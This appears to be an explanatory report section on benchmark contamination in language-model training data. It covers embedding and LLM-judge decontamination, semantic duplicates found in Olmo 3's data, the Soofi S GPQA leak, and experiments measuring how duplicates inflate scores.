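| Training set | Benchmark | Test items with a match | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeExercise-Python | HumanEval | 26 of 164 | 15.9% |
| MathInstruct | MATH | 769 of 5,000 | 15.4% |
| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 of 164 | 12.8% |
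| Evol-Instruct-Code | HumanEval | 13 of 164 | 7.9% |
| FLAN (reasoning subset) | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 | 0.5% |
| WizardLM-Evol-Instruct | MMLU | 75 of 14,042 | 0.5% |

In samples from three pretraining corpora, the tool found matches for between 8.5% and 18.9% of HumanEval. It also found matches for 79 test problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, in the benchmark's own training split, so even a developer who trained only on that split would have trained on versions of these problems. For example, the test split includes "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and the training split includes a question about how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

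The CodeAlpaca matches are a reason to be wary of synthetic data in particular. One is a request for a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, which is also a HumanEval task. The model that wrote it may have been reproducing something from its training data or may have come up with an obvious exercise, but the effect on the benchmark is the same.

Not every match in these counts is a paraphrase. Several of the MathInstruct examples that Yang and colleagues print are word-for-word copies of test problems with a request for a Python program added at the end, and an n-gram filter could have caught the longer ones. Other matches are debatable. One WizardLM example asks for a definition of "nuclear family", and an MMLU question asks what the term means. The training example gives away the answer, but the definition is standard material in sociology textbooks.

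Large developers have been slow to describe methods like this one. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed what developers disclosed about decontamination in nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method named compares strings of text, except for a semantic filter that Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentions but does not explain. Smaller projects have published more. For instance, when an instruction and a test question have a cosine similarity above 0.8, the *IronLLM* developers send the pair to an LLM judge, and people then inspect the results.

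### How often a close match is a duplicate

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how the chance that a training text duplicates a benchmark task changes with the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For each task in two programming benchmarks, MBPP and the harder CodeForces, they took the 0.1% of training texts with the highest similarity and drew 100 at random from each dataset. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as a judge to classify the pairs, about 128,000 in total.

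Even among these nearest texts, fewer than 1% of the pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share of duplicates rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and was between 60% and 85% above 0.8. The figures for the top of the range are less certain because few pairs score that high.

A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore still make a mistake in 15% to 40% of its removals. It would also miss every duplicate that scores below 0.8, and these can outnumber the ones above it. In a hypothetical dataset, 100 pairs score above 0.8 and 70% of them are duplicates, while 2,000 pairs score between 0.5 and 0.6 and 30% of them are duplicates. The first group contains 70 duplicates and the second contains 600. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a practical cut-off of 0.5 to 0.6 for their embedding model, which is low enough that a judge has to pick out the real duplicates.

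Their other two benchmarks give examples of close matches that aren't contamination. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles in which the solver works out, for example, who lives in which house. Apart from copies of the test items, most of its closest matches were much easier puzzles of the same type. For MuSR, which has long murder mysteries, the highest cosine similarity was only about 0.4, and the researchers found no duplicates when they read the matches.

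Natural duplicates are also harder to recognise than the paraphrases that Yang and colleagues made. Only 9.9% of the confirmed CodeForces duplicates were rewordings in the same language. In 63.2% of the duplicates, the training example was a different problem that the same algorithm solves.

### A security model's filter

Cisco's filter for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a cybersecurity chat model, shows how much embedding matches and judged duplicates can differ. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) searched public instruction-tuning and other post-training sets for questions from their benchmarks. They looked for exact matches and for texts in which shared 8-grams covered more than half of the tokens. They then retrieved training examples whose embeddings had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.95 with that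 of a test item, and had an LLM judge check a subset of these pairs.

Each figure below is a share of the benchmark's items.

| Training set | Benchmark | Exact match | Embedding match | Confirmed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | GSM8K | 0% | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| Tülu 3 | HumanEval | 0% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Tülu 3 | CyberMetric-500 (security) | 0% | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| OpenOrca | GSM8K | 0% | 90.6% | 0.8% |
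| Open-Platypus | MATH | 97.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench-RCM (security) | 83.1% | 91.5% | 74.9% |

Open-Platypus and Primus-Reasoning contain items from these benchmarks, as their creators had disclosed, and the judge confirmed most of the matches in both sets. It confirmed very few of the GSM8K matches in Tülu 3 and OpenOrca, presumably because embedding models represent most word problems for schoolchildren similarly. The judge checked only a subset of the pairs, so the figures in the last column may be too low. Still, the contrast with the two sets known to contain test items suggests that most of the embedding matches in the other sets were false.

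Neither exact matching nor 8-gram matching found any HumanEval tasks in Tülu 3, but the language-model judge confirmed matches for 76 of them, or 46.3%.

Weerawardhena and colleagues note that security texts score as highly similar to one another by default. They suggest that embedding models were trained on too little security text to make fine distinctions, and that the models give high scores to texts that share technical vocabulary but not content. For example, one test question is about what problem might follow if a developer uses the "==" operator to compare two strings in a security check. The search matched it, with a cosine similarity above 0.75, to a general question about the difference between "==" and "===" in JavaScript. Because of such cases, the researchers raised their minimum similarity to 0.8.

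The upper limit of 0.95 can exclude near-copies that exact matching also misses. The limit is based on the assumption that exact matching already catches anything closer. The copy of the farmer's question in the previous section, which has "loses" for "sells" and "others" for "more", is not an exact match and shares no 8-gram with the original. If its cosine is above 0.95, which is likely for so small a change, all three searches will miss it. A filter with no upper limit would send it to the judge.

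### What the judge counts as a duplicate

A language-model judge's answers depend on how its prompt defines contamination, and researchers disagree on the definition. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K training problem about the ages of three people that differs from a test problem only in the names and numbers. They left open whether this is contamination, but it is under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition.

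In *What Should We Remove?* (2026), a study of training problems whose answers a program can check, the judge labels each pair SAME, SUBSUMES, VARIANT or DIFFERENT. The filter removes pairs labeled SAME or SUBSUMES. A judge would probably label the stamp problem a VARIANT of the farmer's question, so it would stay in the training set. Two developers who use the same embedding model and judge can report very different amounts of contamination if they disagree about which labels count.

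Spiesberger and colleagues had their judge sort pairs into categories such as "equivalent", for the same task in different words, and "subset", for a test task that is a special case of the training task. To check the judge, they labelled pairs by hand and had it classify each one ten times. It rarely missed an equivalent pair, but it often confused "equivalent" with "exact", which doesn't affect filtering because a filter removes both.

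The judge had the most trouble with subsets, the partial matches mentioned in the first section. For example, one MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string, while a training example asks for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The second program solves the first task if every 0 counts as +1 and every 1 as −1, but the wording doesn't show this. The judge missed 30.4% of subsets for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP, though the CodeForces figure represents only 7 of 23 pairs. It labeled more than half of the missed CodeForces pairs "related", which means that it found a connection but did not classify one solution as covering the other.

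To reduce false positives, the researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, check every pair that the first judge had flagged. This second check cannot recover duplicates that the first judge missed, because it covers only flagged pairs.

Misses in retrieval and judging also compound. If the search retrieves 80% of the duplicates and the judge recognises 83.5% of those, the filter finds about 67% of all duplicates.

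### The cost of removing or judging every close match

Deleting every example near a test item, without using a judge, would mostly remove examples that aren't duplicates. Even for MBPP, whose simple tasks have many duplicates, only about 40% of the nearest 0.1% of training examples were duplicates. The filter could also delete much of the training set. Dolci Instruct SFT has about 2.15 million examples, so the nearest 0.1% is 2,150 examples for each test item. With a benchmark of 500 items, the filter would delete 500 × 2,150 = 1,075,000 examples, half of the set, if no two items shared a neighbour. In practice the total would be lower, because items in one benchmark resemble each other and share many neighbours.

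Having a judge read every pair would keep the good examples but take 1,075,000 calls. Checking only the 100 nearest examples for each item reduces this to 50,000 but misses any duplicates further down the list. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search, the nearest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems. When they checked the 100 nearest texts in each of five datasets, they found a duplicate for 75.9%. A search with k = 1, which Yang and colleagues used for CodeAlpaca and FLAN, would have missed most of these. It also returns at most one training example per test item, so if a training set contains five versions of a question, four stay in.

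A smaller judge makes a deeper search practical. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two open models, of 20 and 30 billion parameters, on about 13,000 pairs each that the Gemini judge had labelled. On held-out pairs, about 97% of those the small models flagged were labelled duplicates. The models found 89% of the labelled duplicates for MBPP and 84% for CodeForces. Since the labels came from the larger judge, these figures measure agreement with it, and the small models may have learned its mistakes about subsets. Each model learned from pairs for a single benchmark, so a developer with a different test would first have to collect new labels.

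## How much contamination survives filtering in real training sets?

Developers can't count the test items their filters missed, but outsiders can look for them if the training data is public. In 2026, researchers searched Olmo 3's training data and found equivalents of most items in two programming benchmarks. That July, people reading the training data for Soofi S, a German model, found test questions that its developers had included by mistake.

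### What the search of Olmo 3 found

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all the data used to train the base model into Olmo 3 Instruct. Besides the instruction-tuning set, this includes about 260,000 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse response to the same request, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. They also searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data in which each source kept its share of the total.

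In the latest version of their paper, the researchers report at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the 468 CodeForces problems and for all 257 MBPP tasks. CodeForces problems come from programming contests, while MBPP tasks are simple enough for entry-level programmers. The average CodeForces problem had a few duplicates, while an MBPP task had tens, up to about a hundred.

These two benchmarks may not be typical. The same search found no duplicates of the murder mysteries in MuSR, and according to the first version of the paper, benchmarks were chosen partly because they were likely to have natural duplicates.

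The figures are also much higher than the 8.5% to 18.9% of HumanEval that Yang and colleagues found in samples of pretraining data. Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of text searched. If each text has a chance p of duplicating a given test item, the chance P of finding at least one duplicate among N texts is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

If p is one in 100 million, a search of 3.5 million texts would find a duplicate for about 3% of test items, and a search of 350 million would find one for 97%. Spiesberger and colleagues say the density of duplicates in their data is consistent with what Yang and colleagues found. As training sets grow, they will therefore contain duplicates of more test items, even if developers filter them as carefully as before.

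These percentages are sensitive to false positives because a single wrongly flagged text makes a test item count as contaminated. The judge checked about 500 texts for each MBPP task. If it wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated texts, it would report about 25 duplicates for a task that had none, so the 100% figure depends heavily on the stronger model that rechecked the flagged pairs. But for about 90% of MBPP tasks, the single most similar text was already a duplicate, which occasional errors by the judge can't explain.

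### What the published filters would have removed

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested the decontamination methods described in developers' published reports on these duplicates. No single method would have removed more than 6.5% of them. All the methods together would have removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates, leaving about 89% and 99.4% in place.

The methods match identical strings or shared n-grams, with n between 10 and 20, but only 15.3% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 2.2% of those for MBPP repeat the test item nearly word for word. The combined methods removed more than the best single one because different rules match different copies, but adding more rules of the same kind could not have raised the totals much.

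The rates would probably be higher on raw data. The Olmo developers had already run their own n-gram filter over much of this data, which removed many of the copies that were easiest to detect. The researchers therefore measured something closer to the benefit of adding a second string-matching filter after the first.

String matching misses test items in other subjects too. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool for corpora of trillions of tokens that also accepts words of similar meaning. Its developers searched for items from seven benchmarks. They list 36 matches that only this looser search flagged and give the result of a manual check for each. They confirmed semantic contamination for items including one on the difference between direct and alternating current. The list doesn't show how common such matches are.

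### Copies, translations and related problems

The Olmo 3 finding depends on a broad definition of a duplicate. To see what kinds of duplicates they had found, Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 1,150 CodeForces and 1,200 MBPP pairs by how the training example relates to the test item.

| Training example | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same words | 15.3% | 2.2% |
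| Same task, reworded | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same task in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary task with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general task | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Some of the examples are clear. One MBPP task is to reverse only the vowels in a piece of text, and the search found a Java program that does exactly that. Another task is to sort a dictionary by value, and its duplicate is a few lines of code with a comment in Chinese.

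A training example can also cover a test item by posing a more general task. For instance, one MBPP task is to check whether two lists share an element, and a training example is to list all the elements they share. Olmo 3's instruction-tuning set also contains the hard version of a CodeForces problem about cutting a birthday cake into triangles, while the benchmark contains the easy version.

Other cases are less clearly contamination. In one CodeForces test problem, the program has to count pairs of numbers that meet a divisibility condition, and the training example has the same task with a more general kind of list. The test problem is the hard version of a contest problem, and it differs from the easy version only in the length of the list, which can reach 500,000 numbers. Lists in the training problem have at most 100,000, so a program fast enough for the training problem might be too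 slow for the test.

Copies, rewordings and translations (the first four rows of the table) make up 27.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 30.4% of the MBPP duplicates. Counting only these would also lower the share of test items considered contaminated. For CodeForces, they amount to about 312 pairs, which would cover at most two-thirds of the 468 problems if each pair involved a different problem. The true share is probably lower, since one problem can have several such duplicates.

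The instructions for the final check were even less strict. The judge had to decide whether the training problem provides significant insight into the algorithm needed for a major part of the test problem, which an example can do without containing a full solution.

For MBPP, the researchers also instructed the judge to compare the tasks and ignore any solutions. Some of the duplicates therefore come with wrong answers. The duplicate of an MBPP task on the volume of a sphere is a function in a C-like language that multiplies by 4/3. In C, dividing the integer 4 by 3 gives 1, so the function returns three-quarters of the correct volume. In another pair, the training example restates a CodeForces problem almost exactly, but the program in its response checks every substring of a text that can have 200,000 letters. A text that long has about 20 billion substrings, far too many to check within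 a contest's time limit. A model that imitates these responses would learn something about the task but also a faulty solution, so the number of duplicates alone doesn't show how much they help.

### When does a common exercise count as contamination?

A training problem can duplicate a benchmark problem without having been copied from it. MBPP asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, for example, which is a standard exercise that any large collection of code will contain. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that many duplicates probably arose independently. They count them anyway because researchers often treat a reasoning benchmark as a test of general abilities, and a training problem with the same solution weakens that evidence wherever it came from.

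This justifies measuring such duplicates, but not deleting them all. The researchers estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP task. At that rate, the 2.15 million examples in Dolci Instruct SFT would include about 860 duplicates per task. Across 257 tasks, that would be about 221,000 examples, or 10% of the set, if no example duplicated more than one task. The real total would be smaller because many tasks overlap. Even so, removing every duplicate would remove much of the material that teaches a model basic programming.

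A programmer who had learned to sort a dictionary from a textbook would not be cheating if the task came up in an exam. The same is true of a model if the exam is meant to test whether it can do ordinary programming tasks. The researchers consider a version of this objection, that developers may want to train on every common task and that the resulting model could be very useful. They reply that developers should then say openly that their scores measure performance on familiar kinds of problems. They also doubt that even a very good model of this kind would do as well on unfamiliar problems as one that generalises.

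The 100% figure for MBPP is weak evidence of a leak, since a search this large would give a similar result for almost any set of elementary tasks. It does, however, make a high MBPP score poor evidence that a model can solve new problems. The 76% for CodeForces is more surprising, because contest organisers try to write problems that competitors haven't seen. But competitors also practise on old problems and learn to recognise which known algorithm a new one needs. Training on the 63.2% of duplicates that share only an algorithm with the test item is more like this practice than like seeing the test item in advance.

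Developers could avoid much of the disagreement by reporting copies, rewordings and translations separately from problems that share only a method. They could delete the first group with little loss, and readers could decide how much the second matters.

### Why the true figures may be higher

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. They searched only 1% of the pretraining data, and within the data they did search, they checked only a sample of the closest texts or the 100 nearest ones. The judge's errors, described in the previous section, also tend to be missed duplicates. These are good reasons to think that Olmo 3's training data contains more duplicates, by the researchers' definition, than they found. Someone who counts only copies, rewordings and translations as duplicates could still consider 76% an overestimate.

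The researchers expect the problem to be worse in the data of the largest commercial developers. Those training sets are bigger, and many now contain synthetic text made by having a model rephrase other text, which is relatively rare in Olmo 3's pretraining data. This seems likely, but nobody outside the companies can check it, and the companies may use filters that they haven't described. The researchers warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated. They could find the duplicates only because its developers published the data, and developers who get blamed for what outsiders find have a reason to stop publishing.

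### Logic puzzles in the reinforcement-learning data

The clearest leak in Olmo 3's data came from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 grid puzzles on which the Olmo developers reported scores. Spiesberger and colleagues compared each puzzle with the ten most similar training texts and found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, with solutions, in the reinforcement-learning set. For grids of 4×4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. The developers have since fixed the leak.

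An n-gram filter easily catches a word-for-word copy of a long puzzle. The most likely explanation is that the developers never compared this training set with this benchmark. If so, a better matching method would not have helped.

Olmo 3 Instruct scored 18% on ZebraLogic after instruction tuning, 28.4% after training on preference pairs and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The researchers found no copies of ZebraLogic puzzles in the preference data, so they attribute the first rise to better reasoning in general. They think copied puzzles in the reinforcement learning data probably caused the second rise, of 4.5 points. This is plausible, but reinforcement learning may also have improved the model's reasoning, as the preference training apparently did. Separating the two effects would require training a model without the copies.

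The model had trained on about half of the puzzles but solved only a third of them, so it did not simply memorise the answers, though the copies may still have helped. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model's own answers rather than training it to imitate a stored solution, so the model learns little from a puzzle it never solves during training.

### How test questions got into Soofi S

Soofi S is an open model for German and English, built by a consortium of German research institutes and companies. Test questions entered its training data at a different stage, the annealing phase of pretraining. In this phase, developers gradually lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and switch to their best data. For Soofi S, that data included a large amount of instruction-tuning material.

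The annealing data included a dataset called QA-base, which had about 3.3 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the total. According to Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, it contained paraphrased training splits of 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. Training on such material is not unusual, and Droste and colleagues point to similar data in Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models. The idea is that a model can learn a benchmark's format from its training split without seeing the test questions.

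This failed for GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. GPQA has only a test set, but on Hugging Face, where developers commonly download benchmarks, that set has the default label "train". The consortium's software selected data by these labels, so it included the GPQA test questions as training data. The consortium then paraphrased them and had them machine-translated into German along with the rest of the selected data.

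The consortium also used GPQA-Diamond, a selection of 198 of the questions, as one of its tests of the model. The score rose from 32.3 to 43.4, a gain of about 22 questions. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the rise was gradual and looked like the model's progress on other tests, so nobody noticed anything wrong during training.

The final score did not look suspicious either. Among models of similar size, Ministral 3 14B scored 40.9 and Qwen3.5 35B-A3B scored 50.0. Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture as Soofi S but different training data, scored 33.8. In the first version of their report, Droste and colleagues attributed Soofi S's strong science results mainly to the reasoning material in the annealing data. When the model came out on July 13, The Decoder credited its gain over Nemotron 3 Nano to the consortium's new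 data recipe.

Readers who examined the published training data then found the GPQA questions, and by July 24 the consortium had documented the mistake in a revised report. The scores alone probably could not have revealed it. A sudden jump might have prompted someone to look, but each training step used only a tiny amount of QA-base, mixed with many other sources that could also have improved the model's science scores.

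### The audit and the withdrawn scores

The consortium audited its data and found that the label had caused the same mistake with three more benchmarks. These were TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions), BLiMP (a test of English grammar) and Inverse Scaling (a set of tasks on which larger models tend to do worse). The consortium had not used any of them to score Soofi S, so it did not need to correct its published results for them.

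It withdrew the GPQA scores, including those for a German version, where Soofi S had scored 41.9. It then recalculated the overall results without GPQA for every model in the comparison, and the ranking stayed the same. Dropping the benchmark for all models was fairer than dropping it only for Soofi S, since another model might have lost one of its best results. The effect on one of the report's main charts could have been larger, because GPQA-Diamond was one of only five groups of results in the chart's capability index.

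The consortium also released a version of QA-base without the affected benchmarks and described the incident on the download pages for the dataset and the model. The new dataset helps other developers, but Soofi S has already trained on the questions, so its TruthfulQA scores may still be too high. The warning on the model's page is therefore at least as important as the corrected data.

Soofi S's 9.6-point lead over Nemotron 3 Nano on GPQA-Diamond is a poor estimate of how much the leak raised its score. The two models trained on different data, and Soofi S also led by 6.7 points on a group of English tests that the consortium had kept out of its design experiments, so some of the GPQA gain may have been real.

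Ellamind, a company in the consortium, checked the other results by testing the model on questions it had never published, and The Decoder reports that the test confirmed them. Unpublished questions are a strong safeguard against leaks, but the check was not independent, because two members of the core team that built Soofi S work for Ellamind. The consortium has also published about 152,000 individual results, which outsiders can examine.

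One result in the original report gives some reason for caution about the programming scores. Soofi S scored slightly higher than Nemotron 3 Nano on HumanEval (73.8 against 72.2) and MBPP (70.2 against 67.5), but lower on LBPP (31.0 against 38.1), a newer benchmark designed with contamination in mind. This pattern would be expected if Soofi S had seen more material resembling the older tests. The evidence is thin, though, because the lead on HumanEval amounts to fewer than three tasks and the benchmarks may simply test different skills.

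Members of the consortium say the incident shows that openness works, and they are right about that. Within days of the release, readers found something the developers had missed throughout training. They could do so because the consortium had listed every source and published QA-base. Readers still cannot search one source, a licensed archive of German newspapers and trade journals that made up 1.3% of the data in the first phase of pretraining.

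### Checking where the data came from

To prevent a repeat, the consortium's developers now keep an allowlist for each dataset of the parts that the original publication identifies as training splits. Their software accepts only those parts, rather than relying on labels. The developers also use n-gram overlap to compare the final training data with all the benchmarks on which they score the model.

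The allowlist addresses the wrong label that let the GPQA questions in, because the original publication shows that the benchmark has no training split. The check takes place before any rewriting, so later paraphrasing or translation by a model does not affect it. It would also have kept out the other three benchmarks, though the consortium did not use them for scoring.

The n-gram screen would probably have missed most of the leaked questions because it runs on the finished training data, after the paraphrasing and translation that make n-gram matching unreliable. It might have caught a few questions that kept a long technical phrase or an unchanged answer option, but a developer can't rely on that. The screen also covers only the benchmarks the consortium uses, so it would not have checked for questions from TruthfulQA, BLiMP or Inverse Scaling.

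The n-gram screen is still useful because an allowlist covers only datasets whose origin the developers know. A test question that someone posted on a web page, or that another company included in an instruction-tuning set, has no label to check, but the screen can find it if the wording is intact. Soofi S's annealing data included many instruction-tuning sets from NVIDIA, and the consortium relied partly on NVIDIA's checks for those sets.

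A genuine training split can also contain versions of test questions. Yang and colleagues found matches for 79 test problems in MATH's training split (see the previous section). An allowlist would admit all of these matches, and paraphrasing them would then hide any that an n-gram filter could have caught.

Developers can also record where the test questions are, so that a filter compares the training data with the right text. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 evaluation datasets* lists benchmarks for cleaning post-training data, along with the column that holds each benchmark's questions and, where necessary, the subset or split. The GPQA entry identifies the Diamond questions without relying on the label "train" or "test". According to the list, developers should include all 57 MMLU subjects, and the text of another benchmark needs processing first.

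Mistakes in such a list are easy to make and hard to notice. If a developer leaves out a subject or names the wrong column, the filter will still run normally and report few matches. The GPQA entry covers only the Diamond subset, so a filter that follows it would not search for the rest of GPQA. To catch a missing benchmark or a wrong column, developers can plant a few known test questions in a copy of the training data and check that the filter finds them. Including paraphrased questions would also show how much rewording the filter can handle.

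## How far does the remaining contamination raise benchmark scores?

A duplicate that gets past a filter raises a benchmark score only if the model learns something from it that helps on the test. In fine-tuning experiments, the effect ranged from zero on one benchmark to more than 20 percentage points on another. The effect is harder to measure in commercial models because outsiders can neither search the training data nor train a second copy without the test questions.

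### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on the original items of both halves. If the model improves only on the half whose duplicates it saw, it has probably memorised particular answers, but if it improves on both halves, it has learned something that applies to the whole benchmark.

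They also tested the model on a control benchmark, a different test of a similar ability, to check whether it had become better at reasoning in general. They paired MuSR's murder mysteries with TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles; MBPP's programming tasks with HumanEval; and ZebraLogic's grid puzzles with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

The researchers made the semantic duplicates themselves, mostly with language models. Each MuSR mystery comes from a tree of facts about the suspects, so a model could write a new story from the same tree. For ZebraLogic, the researchers reworded the clues, shuffled them or replaced one category with another, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, a model reworded the tasks and wrote different Python solutions.

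The table gives accuracy in per cent. The researchers measured both halves against a single baseline score.

| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | No extra training | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | New stories from the same trees | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | No extra training | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
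| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Reworded puzzles | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Reworded, shuffled and new categories | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP | No extra training | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, and new stories helped about as much as exact copies. The model probably learned how to solve such mysteries, for example by checking each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, since it can't have memorised the answers to mysteries it had never seen.

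Some of the gain also came from the quality of the worked answers. Olmo 3 learned to imitate reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR. In otherwise similar runs, the tuned models scored 86% to 87% with reasoning from Opus and 81% to 83% with reasoning from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Duplicates in a real training set may have poor answers or no answers, and the model would then probably gain less.

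The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on the texts in its own training data whose embeddings were closest to the MuSR items. This barely changed its score, so a similar subject is not enough to raise it. But none of those texts was a puzzle of the same kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model learns from duplicates of specific test items or learns the puzzle type in general. Training on new mysteries from the same generator that shared no reasoning trees with the test items would have distinguished the two.

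ZebraLogic is an exception. Exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half, but semantic duplicates made almost no difference, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The researchers suggest that the heavy changes made the puzzles and the worked reasoning too unlike the test. The results are also hard to interpret because Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained about half of the puzzles, so the model had already been trained on many of the "unseen" ones.

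On MBPP, exact copies raised scores by 16.6 points on the seen half but only 2.4 on the unseen half, so the gain on seen items overstates the improvement about sevenfold. Semantic duplicates raised scores by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. The first section wrongly gives 9 points as the unseen half's gain from exact copies. That figure is the seen half's gain from semantic duplicates, and using it makes the overstatement look only twofold.

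The duplicates also raised the score on HumanEval, the control, by 11.7 points, or about 19 more tasks out of 164. One possible reason is that they came with several different solutions to each task and a comment explaining each line, which could teach a model Python more generally. Exact copies, with one solution each, lowered the HumanEval score. Each of these scores has a standard error of between 3 and 4 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

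### Shallow generalization

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to a benchmark's unseen items but not to related benchmarks. It lies between memorising answers and reasoning better. For example, a student who practises on past papers may learn what one examiner likes to ask, and do well on that examiner's next paper without knowing the subject any better.

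MuSR is the clearest example, since scores rose on both halves and stayed flat on the control, TrueDetective. The flat control is weak evidence, though, because TrueDetective may be too hard for Olmo 3 to show a real improvement. The model scored 28%, and random guessing gives about 24%. ARC-Challenge is a weak control for ZebraLogic for a different reason, which is that a model could get better at logic puzzles without learning any science. HumanEval is the best match of the three controls and the only one on which scores rose.

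If shallow generalization is common, a standard way of estimating the effect of contamination doesn't work. Developers often compare a model's score on test items that match the training data with its score on the rest, or drop the matching items and rescore, as Kim and colleagues did. On MuSR, the model tuned on exact copies scored 87.9% on the seen half and 87.3% on the unseen half. A developer who compared these scores would conclude that contamination had added less than a point, although both were more than 20 points above the baseline.

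### A more realistic amount of contamination

In those experiments, the whole training set consisted of duplicates. To imitate real instruction tuning, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed duplicates into ordinary examples at the rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo 3's data, which was four duplicates of each test item per 10,000 examples. They took 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data and replaced 500 with four new versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. For comparison, they trained one model on the original 10,000 examples and another with 500 exact copies in place of the new versions.

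They did this with three untuned models and went through the data ten times. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives about 50%. These are the scores on the 125 mysteries that the models had not seen in any version:

| Model | Before training | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
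| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen items by 10 to 11 points over clean data in all three models, and scores on seen items by 13 to 17 points. All the differences were statistically significant.

The result for Olmo 3 is less solid than the other two because more than half of the final gap comes from a drop in the clean version's score. Halfway through training, the clean and contaminated versions scored about the same on unseen items, at 57.4% and 56.5%. The clean version then fell to 51.0%, while the contaminated version finished only 5 points above the clean version's halfway score. The Qwen models' clean versions kept improving on unseen items, so their gaps don't have this problem.

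The word "realistic" needs some qualification. The rate comes from MBPP, whose elementary tasks are very common, while the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Because they duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set. The same share of Dolci Instruct SFT would be about 107,500 examples. The duplicates were also carefully made, whereas most of the natural ones for CodeForces share only an algorithm with the test item. The experiment shows that a modest share of duplicates among ordinary examples can raise a score by 10 points, but it doesn't show that any published score is 10 points too high.

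*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar figure for exact copies of mathematics and science tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 53.3% after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every item in six benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. The effect varied widely between benchmarks. The score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, while the score on another, AMC 2023, stayed at 77.5%.

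A model tuned on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%. Adding about 3,700 copied items therefore gave more than half the improvement that eighty times as much clean data would have given. But the result was still far below the perfect scores that Yang and colleagues got by training only on test items.

### Model size, further training and answer length

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, studied contamination that enters earlier, during pretraining. They trained dozens of small models from scratch on web text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set (5,000 problems with solutions). Up to about 10 copies, the share of problems the models solved barely changed. It rose sharply at around 100 copies and approached 100% at the highest numbers of copies. For the largest model,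 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. This is a reason for concern about commercial models, although the largest model in the study had only 344 million parameters, far fewer than the models in the fine-tuning experiments above.

The loss on the test solutions, which measures how improbable the model finds them, is more sensitive than the share of correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted it with the formula

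$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

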